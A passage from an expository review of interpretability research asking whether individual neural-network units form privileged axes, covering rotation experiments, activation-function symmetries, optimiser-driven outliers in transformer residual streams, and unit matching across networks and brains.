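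To make a random rotation $Q$, Bau and colleagues filled a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then adjusted its columns to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. This procedure makes every rotation equally likely. Multiplying the activation vector at each grid position by $Q$ gives 256 new values, each a weighted mixture of all the units. On its own, each new axis is a random direction of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues examined. Bau and colleagues then ran Network Dissection on the mixtures as if they were units and found the 80% drop in unique detectors.

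They also tried partial rotations, written $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, if $Q$ turns the axes by 50 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns them by 25. A rotation in 256 dimensions can turn 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies each angle by $\alpha$. The number of matched concepts fell as $\alpha$ increased and the axes moved further from the units. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one that classified scenes and one that classified objects. The count fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

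As in the two-unit example, the rotation removes no information. If the later layers first undo it, the network classifies every image exactly as before.

Later layers can learn to use rotated input even when nobody builds in a correction for the rotation. Zhou and colleagues froze the early layers of an AlexNet, rotated their output, and retrained the later layers from scratch. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained it without the rotation. A network can evidently classify about equally well whether its axes match many concepts or few, so good classification alone doesn't explain why the units match so many.

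Ordinary training can also reduce the number of detectors without reducing accuracy. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values during training, accuracy changed from 50.0% to 50.5% but the number of detectors dropped significantly. They suspected that batch normalisation makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes while it learns. This is a guess, and not obviously a good one, because rescaling units one at a time doesn't by itself make the axes easier to rotate.

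### Networks with no activation function at the layer

If training lines up the axes with concepts, something must distinguish those axes from other directions. The activation function is an obvious candidate, since a rectifier acts on each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on networks with and without a rectifier, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*.

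Godfrey and colleagues started with ResNet-50, an image classifier built from blocks that each add their output to their input. The standard design passes this sum through a rectifier. They trained a version without that rectifier, and it still classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They also examined ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no activation function at this point. For each network, they measured the share of units that matched a concept as they rotated the axes.

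| Network | Activation function on the block's output | Effect of rotation on the share of matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Rectifier | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | Stays about level |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rises |

The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative case because it differs from the standard network only in lacking the rectifier, whereas ConvNeXt differs in many ways. If the units are just one arbitrary set of axes among many, we should expect a level line.

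Both networks without the activation function had far fewer matching units before any rotation, so their counts had little room to fall. I don't think this undermines the result, because the explanation predicts a low starting count. If the units never lined up with concepts, they should do no better than random mixtures even before rotation. But the count could also start low because the layer represents fewer of Broden's concepts along any direction, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

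The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If the original axes were arbitrary, about as many units should match concepts before rotation as after a random one, but fewer did. Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar rise for a layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50. Something other than the presence or absence of a rectifier must affect how many units match concepts.

### How the 2013 and 2017 findings fit together

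The two studies used different tests, and a direction can easily pass the first but fail the second. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the images with the highest readings along a direction resembled one another. Bau and colleagues checked whether the image regions where a direction is strongly active coincide, across a whole dataset, with a concept from a list of named concepts.

In the invented layer with ten classes, for example, the top ten inputs were equally coherent for the random direction $v$ and for the direction pointing straight at the leading class. At the threshold of 2.5, however, the intersection over union with that class is 720/1,485, or about 0.48, for $v$ and 1 for the other direction, which separates the class without error.

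If we marked only the top 0.5% of images, as Network Dissection does with positions, both directions would score about 0.05, because 50 images can't cover much of a class of 1,000. The method can tell directions apart at such a strict threshold only when concepts are rarer than this class, as most of Broden's are. The average object label in Broden has 491 examples, in a collection of more than 60,000 images.

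Zhou and colleagues took five concepts and compared the best unit for each with the best axis of a randomly rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit was a better match, judging by both its score and its top image patches. For heads, the rotated axis's top patches looked highly consistent, but it matched the concept less well than the unit did, which was clear only from the score over the whole dataset.

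Random directions do produce coherent rows of images, as Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. But at least for conv5, the 2017 test contradicts their conclusion that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. They had themselves noted that their analysis left the network's behaviour on most inputs unexplained. The 2017 test doesn't cover everything they discussed, because it needs a grid of positions and they focused on a network's last feature layer, which has no grid in AlexNet.

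### How much weight can the count bear?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Network Dissection for setting its cut-off at 0.04 without giving a reason. Even the best examples Bau and colleagues displayed score only about 0.3. In the network with the most unique detectors, a ResNet, units matched only about a quarter of the concepts, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

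The cut-off is lenient. Suppose a concept covers 1% of all pixels and a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels. The unit passes if about 12% of the pixels it marks lie on the concept. That is far better than the 1% expected by chance, but a "dog detector" could still have about 88% of its strongest responses on something other than dogs.

A low score can also understate how well a unit detects a concept. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5% can score at most 0.1, even if every pixel it marks belongs to the concept. For example, a unit that responds to the noses of airplanes will miss the wings. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a scene classifier that scored only 0.09 for airplanes, on a later version of the method. Yet the unit was a useful, if imperfect, detector: a simple threshold on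 its peak value separated ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

The score also depends on where in the image a unit is active. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit that scored exactly 0 for "ocean" even though ocean scenes were among the images that activated it most.

The scores also depend on Broden's fixed list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit for "the corner of a room" would get no credit, because Broden has no such label, and a unit for the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair". The nearest available label can also be too narrow. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searched for logical combinations of Broden concepts that fitted each unit better than a single label. One apparent "bullring" detector responded to fields in general. In a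 random sample of 128 units, 31% responded to at least some concepts that seemed unrelated.

A unit's label can also change with the threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that matched horses and another that matched paintings when they marked the usual 0.5% of positions with the strongest responses. When they marked a larger share, the best label for both units became the colour brown. A label that fits a unit's strongest responses may describe its weaker ones poorly.

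I think these problems matter less for the rotation experiment than for any single label, because the same list and the same cut-off apply to the units and to the mixtures. They can't easily produce a large drop on their own, but they could exaggerate one. If rotation lowered a detector's score modestly, from 0.05 to 0.038, it would fall below the cut-off and no longer be counted. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs left the ranking of different networks unchanged, but we can't infer from this how much the 80% figure would change.

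Counting distinct concepts adds another distortion, because the count would fall sharply if many of the rotated axes matched the same few common concepts, even if most axes still matched something. Godfrey and colleagues measured the share of matching units instead, and it also fell in the standard ResNet-50, so the direction of the effect seems solid. The 80% figure comes from one layer and one way of counting, and it does not measure the proportion of a layer's meaning carried by single units.

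### Better than random, worse than chosen

A random rotation is a weak baseline because it only compares units with randomly chosen directions. Other directions might still match concepts better than the units do.

Fewer units match concepts after the axes are rotated. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used Broden to compare the best single unit for each concept with a learned combination of units. They gave every unit in the layer a weight and used the weighted sum of the units' marked regions to decide which pixels belonged to the concept. They chose the best unit and learned the weights on one set of images, then scored both on another. The combinations scored higher on average, and up to four times as high for some colours. Most concepts needed only some of the layer's units. In AlexNet's conv5, performance peaked with about eight units for outlining parts and materials, and about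 16 for outlining objects.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied $Q^\alpha$ to 12 models and measured how well the best-matching axis tracked linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The unit axes beat random rotations by only 0.02 to 0.05 in average correlation, depending on the feature, and an optimised rotation beat the unit axes by much more in all 12 models. These measurements come from the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between a model's layers. No activation function acts on its coordinates one by one, so something else must give the unit axes their small advantage there.

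## Why would a network treat its unit axes as special?

Godfrey and colleagues' rotation experiment suggested that the activation function makes unit axes special, and a little algebra shows how it could.

### Which changes of axes can the next layer undo?

Suppose a layer has no activation function. It computes $h = W_1 x$ from its input, and the next layer computes $W_2 h$. Pick any rotation $R$, replace $W_1$ with $R W_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2 R^{-1}$:

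$$(W_2 R^{-1})(R W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The output stays the same, as in the earlier example with two units. The training score depends only on the output, so it is the same whichever set of axes the network uses. This also holds for any invertible matrix in place of $R$.

With a rectifier between the two maps, the trick works only if rotating before the rectifier has the same effect as rotating after it. But the order matters for $h = (1, -1)$ and a 45-degree rotation. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which the rectifier leaves unchanged. Applying the rectifier first gives $(1, 0)$, which the rotation turns into $(0.71, 0.71)$.

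No choice of weights in the next layer can repair the damage, as two more inputs show. The original layer turns $(-1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$. The rotation sends them to $(-1.41, 0)$ and $(-0.71, -0.71)$, and the rectifier then sets both to $(0, 0)$, so no later layer can give them different outputs.

A few changes to the units do leave the network's output the same, even with a rectifier. Two units can be swapped if their outgoing weights are swapped too. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels that. Multiplying by a negative number fails because it changes which inputs the rectifier sets to zero. Godfrey and colleagues proved that reorderings and positive rescalings, alone or combined, are the only invertible changes that the outgoing weights can undo after a rectifier. For a sigmoid, only reorderings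 work. They also proved that the changes a rectifier allows single out the unit axes, because any finite set of directions that all of these changes map onto itself must lie along those axes.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They altered the weights just before one rectifier, either by reordering and rescaling the units or by applying a random rotation, then froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell significantly more with the rotation. This is consistent with the AlexNet result, where later layers handled rotated input almost perfectly, because that rotation came after the rectifier and lost no information.

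### An incentive, not a guarantee

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes of this kind a privileged basis. Part of the architecture, such as an activation function, breaks the symmetry between directions. This makes features, the properties of the input that the network represents and uses, more likely to line up with the axes. In a non-privileged basis, features can point in any direction, so there is no reason to expect one coordinate to be easier to interpret than any other direction.

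A network may treat its unit axes as special because lining up a feature with a unit can reduce error and the number of units needed. Suppose the next layer needs the amount by which feature $a$ exceeds 1, whatever the value of another feature $b$. A single unit that carries $a$, with a constant of −1, computes $\max(a - 1, 0)$ exactly. A unit that carries a mixture of $a$ and $b$ switches on at a value of $a$ that depends on $b$, and no weighted sum of such mixed units gives $\max(a - 1, 0)$ for all values of $a$ and $b$.

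But this doesn't mean that features will line up with the unit axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that they often don't, and describes superposition as an opposing pressure that arises when a network stores more features than it has units. A layer needs a privileged basis before it even makes sense to ask whether its single units are interpretable. The symmetry argument therefore can't settle whether a given layer's units mean anything, but it does identify layers where we have no reason to expect them to.

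### Two kinds of coordinate in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain both kinds of layer space. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its residual stream holds one activation vector for each token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. In an MLP layer, one linear map feeds a set of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second linear map writes the result back to the stream.

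The hidden units of an MLP layer therefore have a privileged basis by construction. The residual stream appears not to have one, because the layers read from and write to it through linear maps. One could rotate the whole stream and build the opposite rotation into every map that reads from it, and the model would behave identically.

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is not what we would expect if the stream's axes were arbitrary. A feature should then point in a random direction and spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each, or about 3% in a stream with 1,280 coordinates.

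Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, set out to find what was breaking the symmetry. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and 20 to 60 of those coordinates produced extreme values in a typical layer. To measure the effect without choosing a cut-off, they used kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of each coordinate's distance from the mean $\mu$ with the square:

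$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\text{average of } (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3. A random direction in a high-dimensional space has coordinates that look like draws from a normal distribution, and so does a sum of random directions, so a stream with arbitrary axes should also have a kurtosis of about 3. If 1,279 coordinates are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single outlier of 20 raises the kurtosis to about 74. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, and after a random rotation of the same vectors it was almost exactly 3.

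Elhage and colleagues then went through the suspects.

- *Normalisation.* Before each layer reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, so it does treat coordinates separately. They replaced it with a version that has a single scale for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and the outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
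- *Rounding.* Computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates might reduce rounding errors. But rotating the finished model hardly changed its error, and models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the original.

The models with built-in rotations also helped narrow down where the special axes come from. In one model, every layer computed in the same set of axes but the stream between layers used a different set, and the outliers appeared in the layers' axes and not in the stream's. When every read and write had its own rotation, only slight traces of the outliers remained. The layers seem to produce the outliers together, and the model can evidently work without these outliers. The main remaining candidate for the cause was Adam, the optimiser used in training, but Elhage and colleagues did not claim to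 have proved it.

### How an optimiser can depend on the axes

An optimiser is the rule for updating a network's weights from the gradient, which lists how steeply the error changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of this average, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace.

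That division makes the axes matter. On Adam's first step, it removes the size of each gradient entry and leaves only the sign, so a gradient of $(3, 1)$ produces a step along $(1, 1)$. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$. Adam again steps along $(1, 1)$, which is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original axes. Adam therefore moves the weights in a different direction after the turn, while SGD steps along the original $(3, 1)$ in both cases.

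*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) showed this in the attention layers of a small transformer. Singh made pairs of models that computed exactly the same function but differed by a rotation of the internal axes in each attention head, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Under SGD, the two models drifted apart no more than rounding errors would explain. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a control pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation.

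Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested the residual stream directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, a running average of past gradients that doesn't depend on the axes. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3 with Adam, but stayed at about 3 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error, and the two optimisers differ in more than their dependence on axes, though Caples and Neuhaus regard the result as conclusive.

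A cleaner test keeps Adam and changes only the axes it works in. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with a variant that rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the resulting step back. They tried it in models with 130 million parameters, together with two changes to the architecture, a normalisation step with a single scale and a modified attention formula that lets a head ignore every token when none is relevant.

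| Optimiser | Attention formula | Normalisation scales | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One | 140 |
| SGD without momentum | Modified | One | 3.2 |
| Adam in rotated axes | Modified | One | 3.0 |
| Adam in rotated axes | Standard | One | 323 |
| Adam in rotated axes | Modified | One per coordinate | 381 |

The first three rows are strong evidence that Adam helps make the unit axes special. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, rotated axes and both architectural changes reduced the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for all tokens except the first, with no loss in performance.

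The last two rows show that Adam doesn't fully explain the outliers. Their return in the last row is unsurprising, because a separate scale for each coordinate makes the axes special again. Their return with the standard attention formula is harder to explain, because that formula never acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time. In longer training runs with that combination, the first token of each text had a kurtosis of 446, compared with 20 for the other tokens. Attention heads tend to concentrate on the first token when they have nothing useful to attend to, which may explain why it needs extreme values but not why those values fall on single axes.

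### Do the outlier coordinates have a job?

*S2D* (2026), a method for making networks easier to compress, treats the extreme values as mostly an artefact of optimisation. Qiu, Huang and colleagues disagree in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026). They found persistent outlier coordinates in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, recent models from three developers, and argue that these coordinates work as a volume control.

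The argument depends on the normalisation step, which divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector. One huge coordinate raises that divisor and so shrinks all the others. The model then multiplies the huge coordinate by a learned scale close to zero (0.004 in one case), so it contributes almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues tested this by capping the activations during training. A cap of 1,000 made the model slightly worse, and a cap of 100 made training fail. When they instead added a small component that could scale down the other coordinates directly, the outliers shrank and the model improved slightly, although they still trained it with Adam.

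These findings are compatible with a role for Adam. The need for a volume control can explain why a model has some very large values, and Adam can help explain why they sit on single coordinates. The separate scales may also favor single coordinates, because one small scale can suppress an outlier on one coordinate but not one spread over hundreds.

Either way, these axes are special without being meaningful, because the same coordinates are large for nearly every token, whatever the text is about, and so their size carries little information about the input. The small advantage De Varda and colleagues found for unit axes in the residual stream could also come from Adam, but the kurtosis experiments don't test this because they measure the coordinates' size, not what they represent.

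If Adam is the main cause of outliers, they should be weaker in newer models trained with a different optimiser, Muon. Singh proved that Muon, like SGD, doesn't depend on the choice of axes within the pairs of matrices studied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Comparing them with Adam-trained models won't fully isolate Adam's effect, however, because developers usually apply Muon only to the transformer's matrices. According to *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026), they train all the other parameters with AdamW, a close relative of Adam.

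### Moving the special directions

The effect of the activation function is hard to isolate because special axes have many possible sources. Bird (2025) isolated it in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by removing the other sources and then changing the directions along which the activation function acts.

Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images from MNIST and CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. The networks had no normalisation, and their random starting weights favoured no axis. Instead of an ordinary activation function such as tanh, which squashes each unit's value separately, Bird used a new one that applied the squashing along a chosen set of directions, which seldom coincided with the unit axes. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions.

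To see whether activation vectors gather around the chosen directions, Bird used a procedure that resembles a rotating spotlight.

1. Pick two of the chosen directions, which together define a plane.
2. Turn a pointer of length 1 through a full circle in that plane, starting at one of the two.
3. At each angle, count the share of activation vectors that lie within a narrow cone around the pointer. In the example above, the cone reached about 26 degrees to each side.
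4. Repeat for the other pairs of directions.

If the vectors are spread evenly, the count stays constant as the pointer turns. If they cluster around the chosen directions, the count rises each time the pointer passes one.

The count was low throughout before training, but afterward it rose and fell in step with the chosen directions. Bird found no clustering around the ordinary unit axes when the activation function acted along other directions. The layer under study had no activation function directly before it that could have mechanically pushed the vectors into place, so training must have adjusted the earlier weights to put them there.

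This is better causal evidence than a comparison between existing architectures, because Bird moved the special directions and the activations moved with them. It also suggests that unit axes are special only because activation functions normally act along them. But the networks were tiny, and in some of them the activations concentrated away from the special directions instead of around them. Clustering also doesn't establish that a unit has a meaning. Bird found some units that behaved like grandmother cells within recognisable subsets of the images, but notes that clustering across a whole dataset only hints at such units.

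### Can a hard task fix the axes?

The activation function explains why unit axes could matter, but not how strongly training should favour any particular set of units. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) addresses this by comparing two networks trained on the same task. It builds on Cao and Yamins's earlier idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task should be more alike.

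A layer of network A can match a layer of network B in two ways, based on their values just before the activation function. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts A's values into B's, and the map can mix the units in any way. In strong alignment, each unit in A corresponds to one unit in B, apart from a possible rescaling.

The first theorem shows that if two neighbouring layers are both weakly aligned, every unit that A uses in the earlier layer must match a single unit of B, even though weak alignment seems to require much less. The proof relies on the kink that a rectifier makes where a unit's value crosses zero. The next layer's response changes slope there, and a linear map can't remove or move the kink. If both networks give matching values before and after the rectifier, their kinks must be in the same places. Each kink belongs to one unit, so the units must match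 too.

The theorem covers only units that are "used", meaning that some inputs fall on each side of the unit's zero point and its outgoing weights aren't all zero. This is where the difficulty of the task comes in. Yamins and Nayebi define it for a layer as $m$, the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given design can reach a given level of error. If the layer has $d$ units and the two networks are weakly aligned as required, then

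$$\text{share of A's units with a match in B} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match. If an easy task requires only 5, the theorem guarantees a match for just 5%.

That result assumes that the two networks already agree at both layers. A second set of theorems assumes agreement only at the final layer. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no two units in a layer duplicate each other, agreement at one layer implies unit-by-unit agreement at the layer before, and so on back through the network. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi also proved approximate versions for networks that roughly agree. In these versions, a mismatch at the final layer can grow with each step backwards, so the guarantee may become weak in a deep network.

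If the conditions hold, the task determines the axes, up to the order and scale of the units, so two networks can't just be rotated copies of each other. This result is stronger than the symmetry argument, which only shows that rotations are detectable. It establishes that units correspond across networks, but not that a person could name what they respond to. For example, two networks could satisfy every theorem and share a unit that responds to both cats and cars.

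In a transformer, the unit-by-unit result holds for the hidden units of MLP layers. In attention layers, whole heads match, but their internal axes can still rotate. The unit-by-unit result fails for the residual stream, where the theory gives only weak alignment, as expected from the symmetry argument. Any special axes in the stream therefore need another explanation, such as the Adam optimizer.

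The two main assumptions are still untested. Real networks may not be minimal, and training may steer weights towards the rare exceptions instead of typical values. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect the latter. They also suspect that $m/d$ is moderate or high in practice, because larger language models keep getting better, which suggests that the added units are useful. This evidence is indirect at best, since a larger model can improve even if many of its units are redundant. They propose estimating $m$ by removing units or retraining narrower layers to see how small a layer can get before the error rises.

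## Do separately trained networks learn the same units?

Another way to test the unit axes is to train the same network twice, from different random starting weights, and check whether similar units appear in both. Unlike Network Dissection, this test needs no list of concepts.

If the unit axes are arbitrary, two separately trained networks may still arrange their inputs in the same pattern, but one pattern will be randomly rotated relative to the other. A unit in one network will then match the other network's units no better than it matches random mixtures of them. If training favours particular axes, a unit should match the other network's units better than it matches the mixtures.

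As with contravariance theory, a good match doesn't show that the units mean anything to a person. De Varda and colleagues point out that research on single units tends to combine two separate claims, that an axis recurs across independently trained systems and that it lines up with a property people can name. Only the second claim requires an outside standard of meaning.

### Finding a unit's counterpart

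Unit 12 in one network has no special relation to unit 12 in another, so experimenters have to search for each unit's counterpart. They usually measure how similar two units are by the Pearson correlation between their values on the same stimuli. The correlation is 1 if the values rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation, and it ignores differences in scale.

1. Show both networks the same stimuli and record every unit's value for each one.
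2. Set some of the stimuli aside for testing.
3. For each unit in the target network, find the source unit that correlates with it most strongly on the remaining stimuli.
4. Calculate the correlation of each of these pairs on the test stimuli, and average over the target units.
5. Rotate the source network's axes by $Q^\alpha$, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

Testing on new stimuli is necessary because, among hundreds of candidates, some source unit will fit the first set well by accident. The rotation is needed because the score can be well above zero even if the axes are arbitrary. Suppose two layers of 256 units hold exactly the same information along randomly rotated axes, and the units in each layer are uncorrelated and equally variable. A source axis will typically correlate with a given target unit by about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, positively or negatively, and the best of the 256 will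 reach about 0.18. In real layers, a few directions often account for much of the variation, which raises this baseline. The drop in the score after rotation is therefore much better evidence about the axes than the score itself.

Early work did not use the rotation. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and matched their units by correlation over ImageNet's validation images. In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched had correlations near 0.3. The estimate above gives a baseline of about 0.25 for that layer's 96 units, so the worst-matched units had essentially no counterpart. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

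Li and colleagues also matched units one-to-one, so that no two units shared a partner. Most units kept the same partner, but some ended up with a much worse one. They suggested that one network might use six units to represent a range of facial features that another represents with five, leaving one unit without a good match. They concluded that small groups of units span the same subspace in different networks, but that the individual units lie along different axes within it.

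### Soft matching in vision networks

The matching in step 3 lets several target units share one source unit. This is convenient when the networks differ in size, but it favours wide networks. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) illustrate the problem with three networks. X has three units, Y has three others that are uncorrelated with X's, and Z has all six. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so Z appears identical to both networks even though X and Y have nothing in common.

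Their remedy is to spread the matching over pairs of units in fixed shares:

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, \rho(x_i, y_j)$$

Here $\rho(x_i, y_j)$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of X and unit $j$ of Y, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of the matching that goes to that pair. No share can be negative. The shares of each unit in X must add up to $1/N_x$ and those of each unit in Y to $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of units. In the example, the shares of each unit in X must add up to 1/3, but at most 1/6 can go to its twin in Z. The remaining 1/6 must go to units with a correlation of 0, so X and Z score 0.5. If two networks have the same number of units, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing.

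Khosla and Williams used this score to test whether networks trained from different starting points learn similar units (the convergent basis hypothesis) or only similar geometry with randomly rotated axes (the arbitrary basis hypothesis).

Khosla and Williams compared two copies of an image classifier called ResNet20 that had different starting weights. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, as the convergent basis hypothesis predicts. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different design, and when they compared networks trained on two different sets of small photographs, one with 10 categories and the other with 100. They describe the shared axes as similar though "obviously not identical". The range of networks was fairly narrow, since all of them were convolutional networks that classify small photographs.

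In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to brains. They found consistent axes across individuals and across networks with different designs and learning objectives. Axes also matched between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images or sounds. They report that the shared axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage of processing.

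Shared axes appear in both the visual cortex and artificial networks, but the importance of faces or food to people could explain only those in the cortex. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help networks perform their task. They trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for avoiding them. In every layer they tried, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

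This evidence is weaker than it seems because soft matching depends on a layer's overall geometry as well as on its axes. The reference network had presumably learned a good geometry, so a network that avoids the reference network's units may lose accuracy because it has to avoid useful information, regardless of which axes carry it. A cleaner comparison would keep the geometry fixed and change only the axes.

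### A contrary result

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. Earlier studies had reordered the units of one wide network to match another, averaged the two sets of weights, and found that the resulting network still worked well, which suggested that wide networks learn nearly the same units. Brown and colleagues measured the match between units directly, by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total covariance (a measure of how much two units vary together).

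Researchers trained pairs of ResNet20 networks at widths up to 32 times the standard one. Averaging the weights of each pair, after reordering the units to match, worked better as the networks got wider, but the match between units barely changed and stayed well below a perfect score of 1. Averaging also improved with width when the researchers left the units in their original order. Wide networks seem to tolerate averaging because they are robust to noise, so successful averaging is poor evidence that their units match.

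Brown and colleagues then compared trained pairs with pairs of untrained networks. The untrained pairs matched better at every width except the narrowest. They took this as evidence against convergence on a shared set of units.

Brown and colleagues disagree with Khosla and Williams less than it seems, because Khosla and Williams compared trained networks with rotated versions of themselves, while Brown and colleagues compared them with untrained networks. Many units in an untrained network may rise and fall together with a simple property of the image, such as contrast. Both the units and mixtures of them would then correlate well between two such networks. Training makes units more varied, which can lower the raw score even while the unit axes gain an advantage over rotated ones.

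De Varda and colleagues later saw such a divergence in language models. In four of the five model sizes they followed through training, the raw match between two training runs peaked early, fell, and only partly recovered. Meanwhile, the advantage of unit axes over rotated axes grew. Brown and colleagues didn't calculate their score on rotated axes, so this explanation is untested for their networks.

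The studies also used different standards for success. Khosla and Williams found agreement reliably better than chance, but such agreement can still be far from the near-identity that Brown and colleagues were looking for.

Brown and colleagues did find that the axes matter within a single network. In an image classifier with 92% accuracy, they randomly rotated one layer's values just before the activation function. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The retrained layers couldn't make up for the rotation, and the damage was worse in deeper layers. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if they had left those layers untrained. These results agree with Godfrey and colleagues' retraining test on a small classifier.

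A network can reach the same accuracy with many different sets of units, but a random rotation of a trained layer is unlikely to produce one of them. Early layers may strongly influence which set a network learns. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights, the two networks' later units matched much more closely.

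### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues' November 2026 study of language models also measured agreement between networks. They used 12 models from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. They averaged the residual-stream vectors of each sentence's tokens. They left out the first token, and often a final punctuation mark, because these had enormous values that inflated the scores.

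They compared each model's axes with three kinds of target.

- *Other language models.* They matched the coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of every other model, using 627 sentences on many subjects. They also matched it with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start.
- *Human brains.* Nine people had read the same sentences in a scanner that measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel in the regions that respond to language, De Varda and colleagues found the coordinate that best predicted its response.
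- *Linguistic features.* Besides grammaticality and the emotional tone of words, these included whether an invented word has the right ending and how strongly people associate a word with each sense.

They matched on the absolute value of the correlation, so a coordinate that falls whenever the target rises also counts as a match. The table gives the average scores for the first two kinds of target.

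| Target | Unit axes | Random rotation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

Rotation lowered the correlation between models only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, which means the share of the target's variation accounted for fell from about 7% to about 6%. But the unit axes did better than the rotated ones in all 12 pairs of models, although the pairs aren't independent because they all include Pythia-160M. The two copies of Pythia-160M matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, yet rotation lowered their score by about the same amount. The agreement between axes therefore doesn't seem to depend on the models having the same design.

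The percentage drops for the brain data are larger mainly because the scores were so low before rotation. The absolute drops are only 0.011 and 0.019. The scores are low in large part because the brain data are noisy. Even for the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two separate sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. Still, all 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. A voxel contains many neurons, so this result can't show that units in a language model match single neurons in a brain.

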